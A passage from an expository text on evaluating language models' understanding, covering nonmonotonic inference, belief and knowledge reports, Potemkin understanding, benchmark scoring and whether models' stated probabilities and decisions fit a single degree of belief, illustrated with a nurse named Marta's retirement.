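Questions 6 and 10 add a fact that changes the right answer. This cannot happen in classical logic, which is monotonic, meaning that a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when we add another. In a 2024 book, Ulf Hlobil and Robert Brandom developed an account of reasoning that doesn't assume monotonicity. Topos Institute's *Taking nonlogical concepts seriously* (2024) illustrates the account with a cat. If an animal is a cat, we have good reason to think it has four legs. If we add that the animal lost a leg, the conclusion no longer follows, although the animal is still a cat.

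Hlobil and Brandom start with a stock of things people can say and a record of which inferences among them are good. They write Γ |~ Δ when a set of premises Γ implies a set of conclusions Δ in much the sense of Brandom's lecture, so that nobody could coherently accept all of Γ and reject all of Δ. If there is nothing on the right, the premises are incompatible. The retirement claim has these relations, among others:

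- Marta retired in March |~ She has no shifts in July
- Marta retired in March, She came back in June |≁ She has no shifts in July
- Marta retired in March, She came back in June |~ She had worked at the hospital before April
- Marta retired in March, She has never had a job |~ (nothing)

The crossed symbol in the second line means the inference is not good. To give the content of "She has no shifts in July" in this way, we would list the sets of premises that support it and the sets that exclude it. Marta's retirement belongs to some sets that support this conclusion and to others that do not, so a list of single premises could not record what her retirement contributes.

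Adding unstated premises, which Sellars rejected, can't rule out every case that would defeat the first inference. A defender of such premises could add that Marta did not come back, so that her return would make a premise false instead of cancelling a good inference. But Marta might also have joined an agency that supplies nurses to the hospital, or agreed to cover for a sick friend, and the tester could rule these out and still think of another case. Topos Institute likewise says that no finite list of logical statements can exclude every unwanted reading of an instruction to a machine. So when the tester marks an inference as good, she means that it is good given what the model has read.

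The formal account also implies that any test can cover only a small part of a claim's content. If each of 20 background facts might be present or absent, a single conclusion has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sets of premises, so the tester has to choose a few. Some of the added facts should change the answer and some should not, because a model that changed its answer whenever it read anything new would pass question 10. For example, "She came back in June" should cancel the conclusion about July but not the one about April, and "She bought a boat in June" should affect neither.

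She also should not work out answers by chaining inferences together. "Marta came back from retirement in June" implies that Marta retired, and that fact on its own is a good reason to leave her off the July rota. But Marta's coming back from retirement is not a reason to leave her off.

Hlobil and Brandom's rules for "not" and "if" let the tester ask about one inference in three ways. The tester can first state that Marta retired and ask whether it follows that she left her post. Under the rule for "not", a conclusion follows from some premises exactly when its negation is incompatible with them, so the tester can also ask whether Marta could have retired and not left her post. Under the rule for "if", the tester can leave out the premise that Marta retired and ask whether she left her post if she retired. A model that treats the inference as good in one form should treat it as good in all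 three.

The rule for "not" fits entailments better than defeasible inferences. Marta's retirement is a good reason to think she draws a pension, so by the rule it would be incoherent to say that she retired and draws none. Most people would find that unusual but possible. For question 5, the tester could instead ask whether it would be surprising to learn that Marta draws no pension.

### Reports of what people know and believe

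"The ward sister knows that Marta retired" implies that Marta retired, but "The ward sister believes that Marta retired" does not. These sentences are a good basis for a pair of questions because only the verb differs. In both cases, the model should also say that the sister believes Marta retired.

In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested 15 models on questions about facts, beliefs and knowledge, and concluded that the models lacked a robust grasp that knowledge requires truth. They extended the work to 24 models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek R1, in a journal article of November 2025. According to Pablo Haya Coll, a computational linguist at the Autonomous University of Madrid, its 13,000 questions cover 13 tasks. Some ask the model to check a step such as "I know that..., so it is true that...", while others ask what a named person believes.

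*Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), Nature Asia's press release on the journal article, compares GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and later models with earlier ones. The newer models judged true statements correctly 91.1% of the time and false ones 91.5% of the time, against 84.8% and 71.5% for the older models. Both groups had more trouble with beliefs stated in the first person. When a user wrote "I believe that...", the newer models were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge that the user held the belief if it was false than if it was true, and the older models were 38.6% less likely. The models tended to correct the false belief instead.

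The newer models did not have the same difficulty with other people's beliefs. With sentences such as "Mary believes that...", a false belief reduced their accuracy by only 1.6%, compared with 15.5% for the older models. Their difficulty is therefore less likely to come from misunderstanding the word "believe" than from training that has taught them to correct users' mistakes, even when the user has asked something else. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (August 2026) has a design suited to checking this, since it varies the wording across 18 verbs of belief and compares instructions that require, permit or forbid fact-checking. A simpler precaution is to ask about an invented person such as Marta, because the model has no stored facts about her with which to correct anyone.

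Verbs vary in how strongly they imply that the clause after them is true. In *Are explicit belief representations necessary?* (NAACL 2025), Pan and Bergen replaced yes-or-no answers with ratings from 0 to 1, using materials from an earlier experiment with people by Judith Degen and Judith Tonhauser. In one item, a model reads that Julian is German and that Paul asks, "Does John know that Julian dances salsa?" It then rates how certain Paul is that Julian dances salsa. In another version Julian is Cuban, which people think makes it more likely that he dances salsa. Pan and Bergen combined 20 such statements with 20 verbs, from "pretend" and "think" to "know" and "be annoyed".

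The background fact affected the ratings of all three models tested (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o), as it does people's ratings. For "know", GPT-4's ratings did not differ significantly from people's. For "think", the three models rated Paul's certainty 0.16 to 0.25 lower than people did.

Pan and Bergen also compared the models with a Bayesian program that represents the speaker's beliefs explicitly. It assumes that a speaker with belief b chooses an utterance u with a probability proportional to

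exp(α · [ln P(b | u) − C(u)])

where P(b | u) is the probability that a literal-minded listener would arrive at b after hearing u, C(u) is the cost of the utterance, and α sets how strongly the speaker prefers the best option. She therefore tends to choose short sentences that convey what she believes. The program reasons backwards from her choice of "know" over "think", and combines the result with how likely the fact was to begin with. It matched people's ratings for these two verbs better than any of the language models. Its score on the Akaike information criterion, where lower is better, was 221.56, compared with 309.29 for GPT-4, 341.99 for GPT-4o and 380.44 for GPT-3.5-turbo.

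Pan and Bergen suggest that a system may need explicit representations of belief to draw these inferences as people do. Their comparison gives this only modest support, because the program's three adjustable parameters had been fitted to people's ratings in earlier work, and the language models had no such fitting. The question's wording also mattered. When Pan and Bergen asked whether Paul believed the statement, instead of whether he was certain of it, GPT-4 no longer distinguished between the verbs as it had before.

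The right answer to such a question can depend on the background. If a colleague asks "Does Ingrid know that Marta retired?", most people will infer that Marta did. They may be less sure after reading that Marta is 31. When a question tests a verb like "know", the tester should either keep the background neutral or collect ratings from people and compare the model's ratings with theirs.

People may also read more into "thinks" than a strict answer key allows. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (February 2026) covers 41 models with public parameters, using stories in which someone's belief about where an object is may be out of date. It reports that both people and models leaned towards attributing the incorrect belief when the question used "thinks", perhaps because "John thinks so" can hint that John is wrong. The lean was stronger on average in larger models. So a model that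 reads "The planner thinks Marta has retired" and answers that Marta has not is wrong, but perhaps for the same reason a person would be.

### Scoring the set

The simplest score is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, but improvement on common types can hide a decline on rare ones. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026), models answered queries that took a true, false or mixed claim for granted to varying degrees. When the reasoning setting of the open model GPT-OSS 20B was changed from off to medium, its overall accuracy rose from 48.9% to 65.4%. Its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 60.7% on false claims but fell from 25.7% to 7.9% on mixed ones. GPT-5 Mini also improved overall, from 62.0% to 67.1%, while its accuracy on mixed claims fell from 22.1% to 17.5%.

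These are smaller models from 2025, and the queries also required them to know whether the claims were true. The results are therefore weak evidence about how well the strongest current models handle a presupposition when given the relevant facts. But they justify reporting each type separately. For the retirement claim, a tester would report separate scores for entailments, presuppositions and each of the other types, and another for the questions whose right answer is "can't tell".

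A single set contains only one or two questions of each type, which is too few to calculate a useful percentage. The tester can produce more sets by keeping the structure and changing the person, the employer and the dates. For example, one version could be about a driver who retired from a bus company in October. With 100 versions, she has 100 answers to each of the 12 questions.

She can then also score by whole set, counting a version as correct only if all 12 answers are right. This fits the idea of inferential role better, but it is also much stricter. If a model gets each answer right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting the whole set right is

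0.9¹² ≈ 0.28

or 28%. To get the whole set right 90% of the time, it would need to be right on about 99.1% of the individual questions. Guessing among three answers would succeed about once in 531,000 attempts.

Errors are seldom independent, and comparing the two scores shows whether they are scattered or clustered. Suppose two models both answer 90% of the questions correctly over the 100 versions. One gets 28 versions entirely right, as independence would predict, so its mistakes are probably scattered slips. The other gets 85 entirely right and does badly on the remaining 15, which are the versions with an unusual employer. The second model may have a gap in its understanding, and the tester knows to look for it in cases like those 15. With only 100 versions, chance alone could put the first model's count anywhere between about 19 and 37, so the tester should not read much into a difference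 of a few versions.

People would not get every set right either. The majority answers that Basmov and colleagues collected were right 97.55% of the time. At that rate, if errors were independent, a group of three people would get all 12 answers in a set right about 74% of the time. The figure might well be lower for the retirement questions, because they are harder.

With whole-set scoring, one badly worded question can also make a model fail every version. If people disagree about the answer to question 8, a model could fail all 100 sets because of it. A hospital that wants help with rotas could instead count a version as a success if the model answers questions 1, 3, 4, 9 and 10 correctly, and report results on the other questions by type. A model that answers each question correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right 59% of the time.

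## Comparing what a model can define with what it can apply

A single question about what "retire" means is an unreliable substitute for the 12 questions about Marta when testing a language model. A person who can define a word clearly can usually apply it too, but *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's correct definition is not reliable evidence that it can do the same. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. Asked to complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", it then ended the third line with "soft". When asked separately about the two words, it seemed to recognise that they do not rhyme. The paper calls such a failure a potemkin, after the Potemkin villages, elaborate facades with nothing behind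 them.

### Why a short exam works for people

An exam contains only a tiny fraction of the questions an examiner could ask about a subject. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that it still tests understanding because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, structured ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two examples expose the mistake.

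To make this exact, they take the set X of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples of it. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that gives each string in X the value 1 if it counts as valid and 0 if it does not. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone is a smallest possible set S of strings for which the following holds:

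if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

Anyone who gets everything in the keystone right must have the concept right. The invented table below applies this to "retire".

| Interpretation | Marta takes early retirement at 58 | Jonas leaves for a job at another hospital | Ingrid's husband retires and she works on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Anyone who leaves a job has retired | 1 | 1 | 0 |
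| Nobody under 65 can retire | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anyone named near the word "retire" has retired | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose that people only have one of the first three interpretations. The cases of Marta and Jonas then form a keystone, because anyone with a mistaken interpretation gets one of them wrong, and neither case would be enough by itself. A model that follows the rule in the last row gets both right but wrongly classifies Ingrid as retired. Formally, a model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation matches f\* on every string in a keystone but differs from it on some other string. Each string on which it differs, such as the one about Ingrid, is a potemkin.

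Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystones are valid tests for models if F_l, the set of interpretations that models can have, is the same as F_h, the set that people can have. A weaker condition would be enough, namely that models have no interpretations that people lack. But if a model could have any interpretation, the only keystone would be the complete list of strings, because for any string the tester left out, some interpretation would be wrong about that string alone.

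Ordinary sampling does not remove the problem. A model that scores 95% on a random sample of questions from a school exam should score about 95% on another sample from the same exam. But a hospital cannot infer from that score how well the model will handle its staff rotas, because the sample contained only exam questions.

The framework covers concepts (rules for sorting cases) but not single facts, such as the year Abraham Lincoln was born. It therefore applies to the word "retire" in the claim about Marta. A model could have that concept exactly right and still fail to connect the claim to her shifts.

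### What seven models could define and apply

The benchmark covers 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques such as the haiku, 9 ideas from game theory such as the zero-sum game, and 11 psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define each concept and graded the 224 definitions themselves. They judged 94.2% correct, or 211 definitions. For the concepts that a model had defined correctly, they scored it on three kinds of task:

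- **Classification.** The model decides whether an example is a true instance of the concept. Some of the literary examples came from poetry competitions held after the models' training data ended, and doctoral students in economics wrote the examples from game theory. For the biases, the researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and hired psychologists to label them.
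- **Generation.** The model produces an instance that meets extra conditions. It might have to write a literary example about friendship that uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity".
- **Editing.** The model changes an example so that it becomes, or stops being, an instance of the concept. For instance, it might fill a gap in a haiku or add a line to a Reddit post that makes a bias obvious.

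The models date from 2024 and early 2025. The table gives their Potemkin rates and the share of right answers in classification, which is calculated from those rates.

| Model | Classification | Right answers in classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0.57 | 71.5% | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 75.5% | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 73.5% | 0.38 | 0.35 |
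| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 73% | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 71.5% | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 76.5% | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 0.66 | 67% | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Overall | 0.55 | 72.5% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The main table in the conference version lists the overall classification rate as 0.44. This looks like a misprint, because the seven models' rates average 0.55 and the paper's breakdown by domain also gives 0.55.

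For generation and editing, the Potemkin rate is simply the share of wrong answers, so a rate of 0.40 means that 60% were right. Someone who guesses at a yes-or-no classification question is wrong half the time, so for these questions the researchers doubled the share of wrong answers. If a is the share of right answers, the rate is

P = 2(1 − a)

A rate of 0.55 therefore means that 27.5% of the answers were wrong and 72.5% were right. Models did better at classification than at the other tasks, although classification has the highest Potemkin rate.

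Doubling makes sense if a model either knows an answer or guesses. A model that knows 45% of the answers and guesses the other 55% will get half of its guesses right, for a score of 45 + 27.5 = 72.5%. Doubling its 27.5% error rate gives 0.55, the share of questions on which it guessed. But if a model follows a wrong rule instead of guessing, the undoubled 27.5% is more informative. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the doubling for inflating the numbers, but makes the opposite mistake by halving every rate in the table, including those for generation and editing, which were never doubled.

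Guessing gets two-thirds of questions wrong when there are three possible answers, such as "yes", "no" and "can't tell", so multiplying the share of wrong answers by 1.5 gives a comparable rate.

### How hard the questions were

A model can fail to apply a concept because the task is hard for some other reason. The results by domain suggest that this happened fairly often. Averaging the seven models' published rates and converting them to right answers gives these figures:

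| Domain | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 73% | 60% | 66% |
| Game theory | 79% | 29% | 58% |
| Psychological biases | 65% | 84% | 71% |

The models were best at recognising examples from game theory and worst at recognising examples of the biases, but when they had to produce examples, they did best on the biases and worst on game theory. If the scores mainly reflected how well the models grasped the concepts, a domain that was easy on one task should also have been fairly easy on the other.

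The design of the tasks is a likelier explanation. An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. To produce an example, a model had to write a three-by-three table of payoffs with a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, sometimes without repeating any payoff. Even an economist who fully understood the idea might need a few attempts. Each model also gave only one answer per concept in this task, so its score for generation in game theory is based on at most nine answers.

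The Reddit posts posed a different difficulty, because competent people can disagree about how to classify them, as they might about question 8 in the retirement set. In one post, a young man worries because his girlfriend never lets him see her phone. The psychologists had to decide whether he showed naive cynicism, the assumption that other people's motives are more selfish than one's own. Three of them judged each case, and the majority view counted as the right answer. But leaving out the biases would raise the share of right answers in classification only to about 75%, so disputed labels cannot account for most of the errors.

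Four of the 12 literary concepts (haiku, Shakespearean sonnet, slant rhyme and anapest) depend on how words sound. Models process text as tokens, so a model may define a haiku correctly and still miscount the syllables.

To answer the objection that people would fail these tasks too, Mancoridis and colleagues gave examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept would not make, such as offering "glow" and "leather" as a slant rhyme (a pair of words that almost rhyme). Each example is convincing, but the researchers picked them for this purpose, so we can't use them to estimate what proportion of the errors were of this kind.

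The study has no scores from people on the same items, which would have settled the matter. As a hypothetical example, if people who had defined the concepts correctly got 85% of the classification questions right, their Potemkin rate would be 0.30, and only the remaining 0.25 of the models' 0.55 would need an explanation specific to models. If people got 98% right, their rate would be 0.04 and the original conclusion would hold almost unchanged.

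### Whether a definition is a fair keystone

The LessWrong post also objects that students memorise definitions and pass exams without understanding much. Stich's son, who could assert that E = mc² at eight, was in a similar position. If many people can define a concept but misapply it, then a definition is not a keystone even for people, and a model that does the same is failing in a way that people also fail.

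Conversely, people apply many concepts well without being able to define them. In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus proposes that justice is paying back what one owes. Socrates objects that it would be wrong to return a weapon to a friend who has gone mad since lending it. *The Counterexample Game* (2026) sets up a similar exchange between instances of a model, in which one defines a concept such as "friend", another looks for a counterexample, and another repairs the definition. If a model defines "retire" as "stop working for good", Marta's return in June is a counterexample, but most people who would accept that definition can still plan a rota.

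Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They grant that we might not credit a student with understanding the quadratic formula until she has used it a few times. So they ran a simulation with larger keystones, in which a model had to define a concept and also get up to four classification questions right. The model counted as understanding the concept if it then got ten further questions right. The average score was 0.19 with the definition alone and 0.40 with four classification questions added.

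The standard is severe for the same reason as whole-set scoring. A model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would meet it only 35% of the time, so the rise is less disappointing than it looks. It is more interesting that the rise was so gradual. Suppose that models fully grasped 45% of the concepts and guessed about the rest. A guesser gets four answers in a row right only once in 16 attempts, so the larger keystone would have screened out almost all of the guessing, and the score would have risen from about 0.45 to about 0.93. The gradual rise therefore suggests that models had many concepts partly right, which fits the view that understanding comes in degrees better than the view that their understanding is a facade.

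None of these objections justifies inferring from a correct definition that a model can apply the concept. The seven models almost always defined the concepts correctly but got more than a quarter of the classification questions wrong. Whether or not people would have done better, a correct definition of "retire" from one of these models would have been weak evidence that it could tell who had retired.

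### Checking a model against its own answers

Two years earlier, researchers had noticed gaps between producing an answer and judging one. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West and colleagues (2023) proposed that models learn to generate good text without the understanding people normally need to do so. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and people write answers to the same tasks, then pick the right answer from a list. On 10 of 13 language datasets, at least one of the models beat people at writing but lost to them at picking. In a news summarisation task, GPT-4 picked the right summary every time when the wrong ones were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong.

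Unlike the Potemkin study, this comparison includes scores from people. West and colleagues also asked models questions about text the models had written. For that test, they assumed, without measuring, that people could answer such questions about their own writing almost perfectly.

Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, measured whether a model accepts its own answers. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but said "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. A model that called everything correct would pass a test that only asked it to check answers it had given as correct. For some tasks, the researchers therefore asked the model for both right and deliberately wrong answers, and counted it as consistent only if it accepted the right ones and rejected the wrong ones. For other tasks, the model had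 to choose between two texts presented in random order. Guessing scores 50% on both kinds of task. GPT-4 was consistent 75.8% of the time on average, 95.3% on factual questions and 62% on arithmetic puzzles that required planning.

They then trained a smaller model, Alpaca-30B, on only those of its own answers that it had judged consistently, without labels showing which were right. Its consistency rose from 60% to 93%, and its answers and judgements also improved. This result is useful for building reliable models, but it complicates testing, because a model could also learn to produce answers and judgements that agree but are wrong.

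Mancoridis and colleagues used a similar test to find out whether models had consistent but mistaken concepts or conflicting ones. Nine models (the original seven plus OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini) each produced five true and five false examples of each of the 32 concepts, then judged in a separate prompt whether each was a true example. The researchers doubled the share of mismatches, as they had for classification, and called the result incoherence. It was 0.22 overall, so the models contradicted themselves on about 11% of their examples. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, whereas o3-mini scored 0.03 and DeepSeek-R1 0.04.

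The paper concludes that the failures reflect deeper incoherence in how models represent concepts. That may be true of GPT-4o, but DeepSeek-R1 almost never contradicted itself and still had a Potemkin rate of 0.47 in classification. Conflicting concepts probably didn't cause most of its errors. They could instead come from stable misunderstandings, disputed labels, or test items harder than the examples it made up for itself.

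The study's other procedure needs no human graders, so it can cover many more subjects. It has four steps:

1. The model answers a question from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The procedure continues only if the answer is right.
2. The model writes five new questions that test the same concept.
3. It answers each of them, and also writes a version of the answer with a subtle error in it.
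4. In a separate prompt, the same model grades the answers. It should accept the originals and reject the altered ones, and anything else counts as a potemkin.

In one example, Claude correctly identified second cousins as people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents. It then wrote a question about two people at a family reunion whose great-grandfathers were brothers, and answered that they were third cousins. That answer is right, but Claude graded it as wrong.

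The overall rate was 0.62 after doubling, and individual models ranged from 0.36 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.86 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this is a lower bound on the true failure rate. If the model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grading was wrong, and both are failures to apply the concept. If it gives a wrong answer and then accepts it, it has also failed, but the procedure does not count that failure.

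This reasoning supports the figure before doubling, 31%, as the minimum share of gradings in which a mistake occurred. Doubling it adds an assumption about guessing that the argument doesn't contain. The reasoning also requires every question to have a clear answer, and models wrote these questions. Not every mistake is a misunderstanding, either. Under the instructions, the grader was to accept an answer only if all of it was correct, including the reasoning, so a slip in one line of an explanation counted as much as confusion about the concept. This might help explain why o3-mini, which hardly ever contradicted itself about simple examples, had a rate of 0.66 here.

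### Evidence from newer models

There appears to be no published re-run of the Potemkin benchmark on models from 2026, so the rates above should not be applied to them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still cites the study as a sign of shallowness and repeats its conclusion that models fail in ways that no human who could give the definition would. That part of the conclusion remains open because the human scores are missing.

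Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) report a related experiment on newer models in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*. They asked five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, whether definitions from an international standard were correct, and repeated the test with 4,618 false versions made by deleting a phrase or swapping key words. All five models were much better at identifying the false definitions than at accepting the real ones. Ejaz and colleagues had expected the models to recognise the real definitions almost perfectly, since the standard was probably in the training data, and to miss many of the false ones. Most of the models tended to look for faults, or even to invent them, but Opus 4.6 was too lenient and often accepted a definition after noticing a problem with it.

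The models in this experiment judged definitions but did not have to apply them. Some of the false versions may also have been easy to reject on grammar alone. One described a hyperparameter as a "variable used to define the structure and how it is trained", with the words "of a neural network" missing after "structure". Still, the bias towards rejection matters for any test in which a model grades definitions or its own answers. A model that rejects everything will catch every altered answer, but it will also reject its own correct answers, and the automated procedure would count those rejections as potemkins.

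A tester can avoid most of these problems for "retire" by writing plain cases and giving them to people as well. She first asks the model to define the word, then to sort 40 short staff notices, half about retirements and half about resignations, transfers and dismissals. If it gets 34 right, its Potemkin rate is 2 × 6/40 = 0.30. She should report its errors on the two halves separately, because six missed retirements would point to a different fault from six resignations mistaken for retirements. If nurses who can define the word get 39 right, their rate is 0.05, and the difficulty of the notices does not explain the model's higher rate.

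## Checking whether a model's answers and decisions fit one belief

A tester can also compare a model's answers with one another, which doesn't require an answer key. Suppose a planner has no notice about Marta Olsen, only the letter about her pension and the advert for her post. In separate conversations, the planner asks a model how likely it is that Marta has retired, whether to leave her off the April rota, and whether to accept a bet at even odds that she has retired. If the model gives a probability of 90% but declines the bet, either the 90% doesn't express what guides its decisions, or something besides the probability is influencing them.

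Interpretationists hold that a belief is whatever best explains and predicts behaviour. If they are right, a model that believes to some degree that Marta has retired should respond to all three requests as we would expect from that degree of belief. We should then be able to predict both its answers and its choices from a single unobserved number, its degree of belief.

### Sixteen questions about one event

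Smolin and Wilder tested this idea on nine models in three domains, with 500 cases in each. In the first domain, a model read a patient's profile from a US health survey and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which most players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and it judged one of the players. In the third, it read the materials of a social science experiment and judged whether the average outcome would be higher in condition A than in condition B.

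Each case came with 16 requests. In three, the model had to estimate how likely the event was, once as a number, once on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and once by choosing among five ranges. In the other 13, it had to make a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these 13 left the standard for deciding to the model, four set a threshold, four stated how much worse it would be to miss a sick patient than to screen a healthy one, and four offered a bet.

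Smolin and Wilder matched the thresholds, costs and bets. If the patient is ill with probability p, a bet that wins r points if the patient is ill and otherwise loses one point has the expected value

p·r − (1 − p)

which is above zero when p is greater than 1/(r + 1). When r is 9, this threshold is 10%. The model should therefore make the same decision if it can win nine points, if a missed case costs nine times as much as a needless screening, or if the instruction is to screen at 10% or above. The other values of r were 2, 4 and 19, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 20% and 5%.

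The hidden degree of belief is z, a number between 0 and 1. For each kind of decision, the probability that the model acts (a = 1) depends on z as follows:

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · logit(z)

Here logit(x) is ln(x/(1 − x)), which maps numbers between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line. The constant α reflects how ready the model is to act on that kind of request, and β reflects how sharply its choice depends on its belief. If α = −1, β = 2 and z = 0.7, then logit(0.7) = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.847, and the right-hand side is −1 + 2 × 0.847 = 0.694. The probability of acting is then 1/(1 + e^−0.694), or about 0.67. It would be 0.27 if z were 0.5 and 0.97 if z were 0.9. The model is equally likely to act or not when z is about 0.62, which we can treat as its decision threshold for that request.

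When the model states a probability as a number, the formula assumes that its answers vary around z, so z is on the same scale as ordinary probabilities.

### How well one number predicted the rest

Smolin and Wilder estimated the constants on most of the cases and kept about a fifth for testing. For each test case, they inferred z from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the answers.

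One measure is concordance, which compares two patients, one the model chose to screen and one it did not. The prediction is concordant if it gave the first patient the higher chance of screening, which guessing would do half the time. For highly capable models, concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95. R², which compares the prediction's errors with those from always predicting the average answer, was 60% to 90%. Less capable models scored much lower, roughly in line with their general ability.

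These predictions concerned new cases but familiar kinds of request. To predict unfamiliar ones, Smolin and Wilder used a version of the formula with the same two constants for every request:

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

where τ is the threshold that the instruction implies. They fitted it to two of the three framings (thresholds, costs and bets) and predicted the third, then did the same with the domains. In the hardest version, both the framing and the domain were new. An observer might have seen a model apply thresholds and costs to patients and werewolves, and would then predict which bets it would take on experiments. For the most capable models, the predictions still ranked decisions almost perfectly, and R² was roughly 0.6 to 0.8. Predictions for weaker models became significantly less accurate.

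The weaker models' choices varied only loosely with z and depended on the framing. These models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent instruction. Such a model might put the chance that Marta has retired at 60% and still decline a bet that wins two points if she has and loses one if she hasn't, even though the bet would gain 0.8 points on average. Its reluctance to bet may be a stable habit, like a person's aversion to risk, and the formula can represent it with a different α. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models have degrees of belief too, but don't necessarily hold them as probabilities.

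For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the answers together. A tester can therefore usually ask a strong model only for its probability, but should question a weak one in several ways.

The tester should also ask more than once, because a model's belief can change while it reasons. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate pieces of reasoning for each of 30 cases per domain, then sampled five probabilities after each piece. Typically, about half of the variation within a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. If a model reasons about the pension letter twice and arrives at 60% and 85%, the tester has to decide whether she wants to know what it believes in general or in a particular conversation.

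Some choices in the study limit how far its results apply. No threshold was above 33.3%, so the matched decisions didn't test how models act when they are told to be nearly certain. Smolin and Wilder excluded every case in which any of the 16 answers was in the wrong format, which removed 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B. Each request was also for a single decision, whereas a planner might work with a model on a rota all afternoon.

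### Why the formula has to be simple

With a flexible enough formula, one number can fit any behaviour. Suppose a model makes its 13 decisions about a patient by tossing a coin. We can write each "yes" as 1 and each "no" as 0, put the digits after a decimal point, and call the result z. The formula then gives each decision by reading the matching digit of z. If z is 0.1011001110100, the third digit is 1, so the third decision is "yes". This reproduces every decision, although the model has no opinion about the patient.

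Smolin and Wilder's formula rules this out by requiring β to be positive, so that a higher z always makes the model more likely to act. Answers read off the digits of z break this requirement, because z can rise from 0.0111 to 0.1000 while three of the four answers change from yes to no. The formula also treats the answers as independent once z is known, so any other link between them would make the predictions worse. The held-out test is a further safeguard, because nobody can work out the other digits from the three answers about likelihood.

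The constraints come from a theory of agents who roughly pursue goals, which Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They faced the same difficulty with preferences. If we let a planner's preferences depend on every detail of the evidence, we can explain any rota by saying that she likes to leave people off after reading that particular letter, whatever she believes. So they allowed preferences to depend only on the action and on what is true. As such an agent's belief gets stronger, her choices must shift towards actions that are better if the belief is true. Her belief must also contain everything she knows that bears on the decision.

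To check the second condition, Yamin and colleagues asked models for a probability and a decision in separate conversations. Suppose a model gives 50 patients a 30% chance of being ill. If the ones it chooses to treat turn out to be ill more often than the others, its decisions reveal information that its stated probability left out. In four medical settings, they found that models' decisions did reveal such information, but the discrepancy was small for the strongest models. A model that chose and reported at random would also pass, so the check is useful only together with the condition on choices.

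Smolin and Wilder also tried two looser versions of their formula, one with a more flexible curve and one with two hidden numbers instead of one. Neither made noticeably better predictions. This supports the simple formula for these 16 requests, but the requests all concern the same event, which may be why a second hidden number added little.

### What one number leaves out

A simple program could pass much of this test. It could add up points for a patient's age, diabetes and blood pressure, convert the total into a probability, and compare it with whatever threshold the instruction implies. That single probability would predict the program's decisions perfectly, but the program would have no information about what a kidney is or what happens to people whose kidneys fail.

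Language models have more general knowledge than the calculator, but Smolin and Wilder's requests didn't test whether a model connects that knowledge to the patient. All 16 depended on how likely the event was, and none required the model to work out what else would be true if it had happened. In a version of the test about Marta, a model could give consistent probabilities, rotas and bets and still deny that she ever worked at the hospital. The result therefore supports the claim that a capable model acts on a degree of belief about something, but other questions are needed to establish how much of the retirement claim that belief covers.

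A tester can combine the two approaches by asking for degrees of belief in related claims. She might write 500 staff files with varying evidence that the person retired, then ask the model how likely each person is to have retired and how likely each is to have left the post. Because retiring from a post entails leaving it, the second number should never be lower than the first. If a model puts the chance that Marta retired at 70% and the chance that she left at 50%, it has failed to connect the two claims, even if each number predicts a separate set of decisions well.

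### "It's raining, but I don't believe it"

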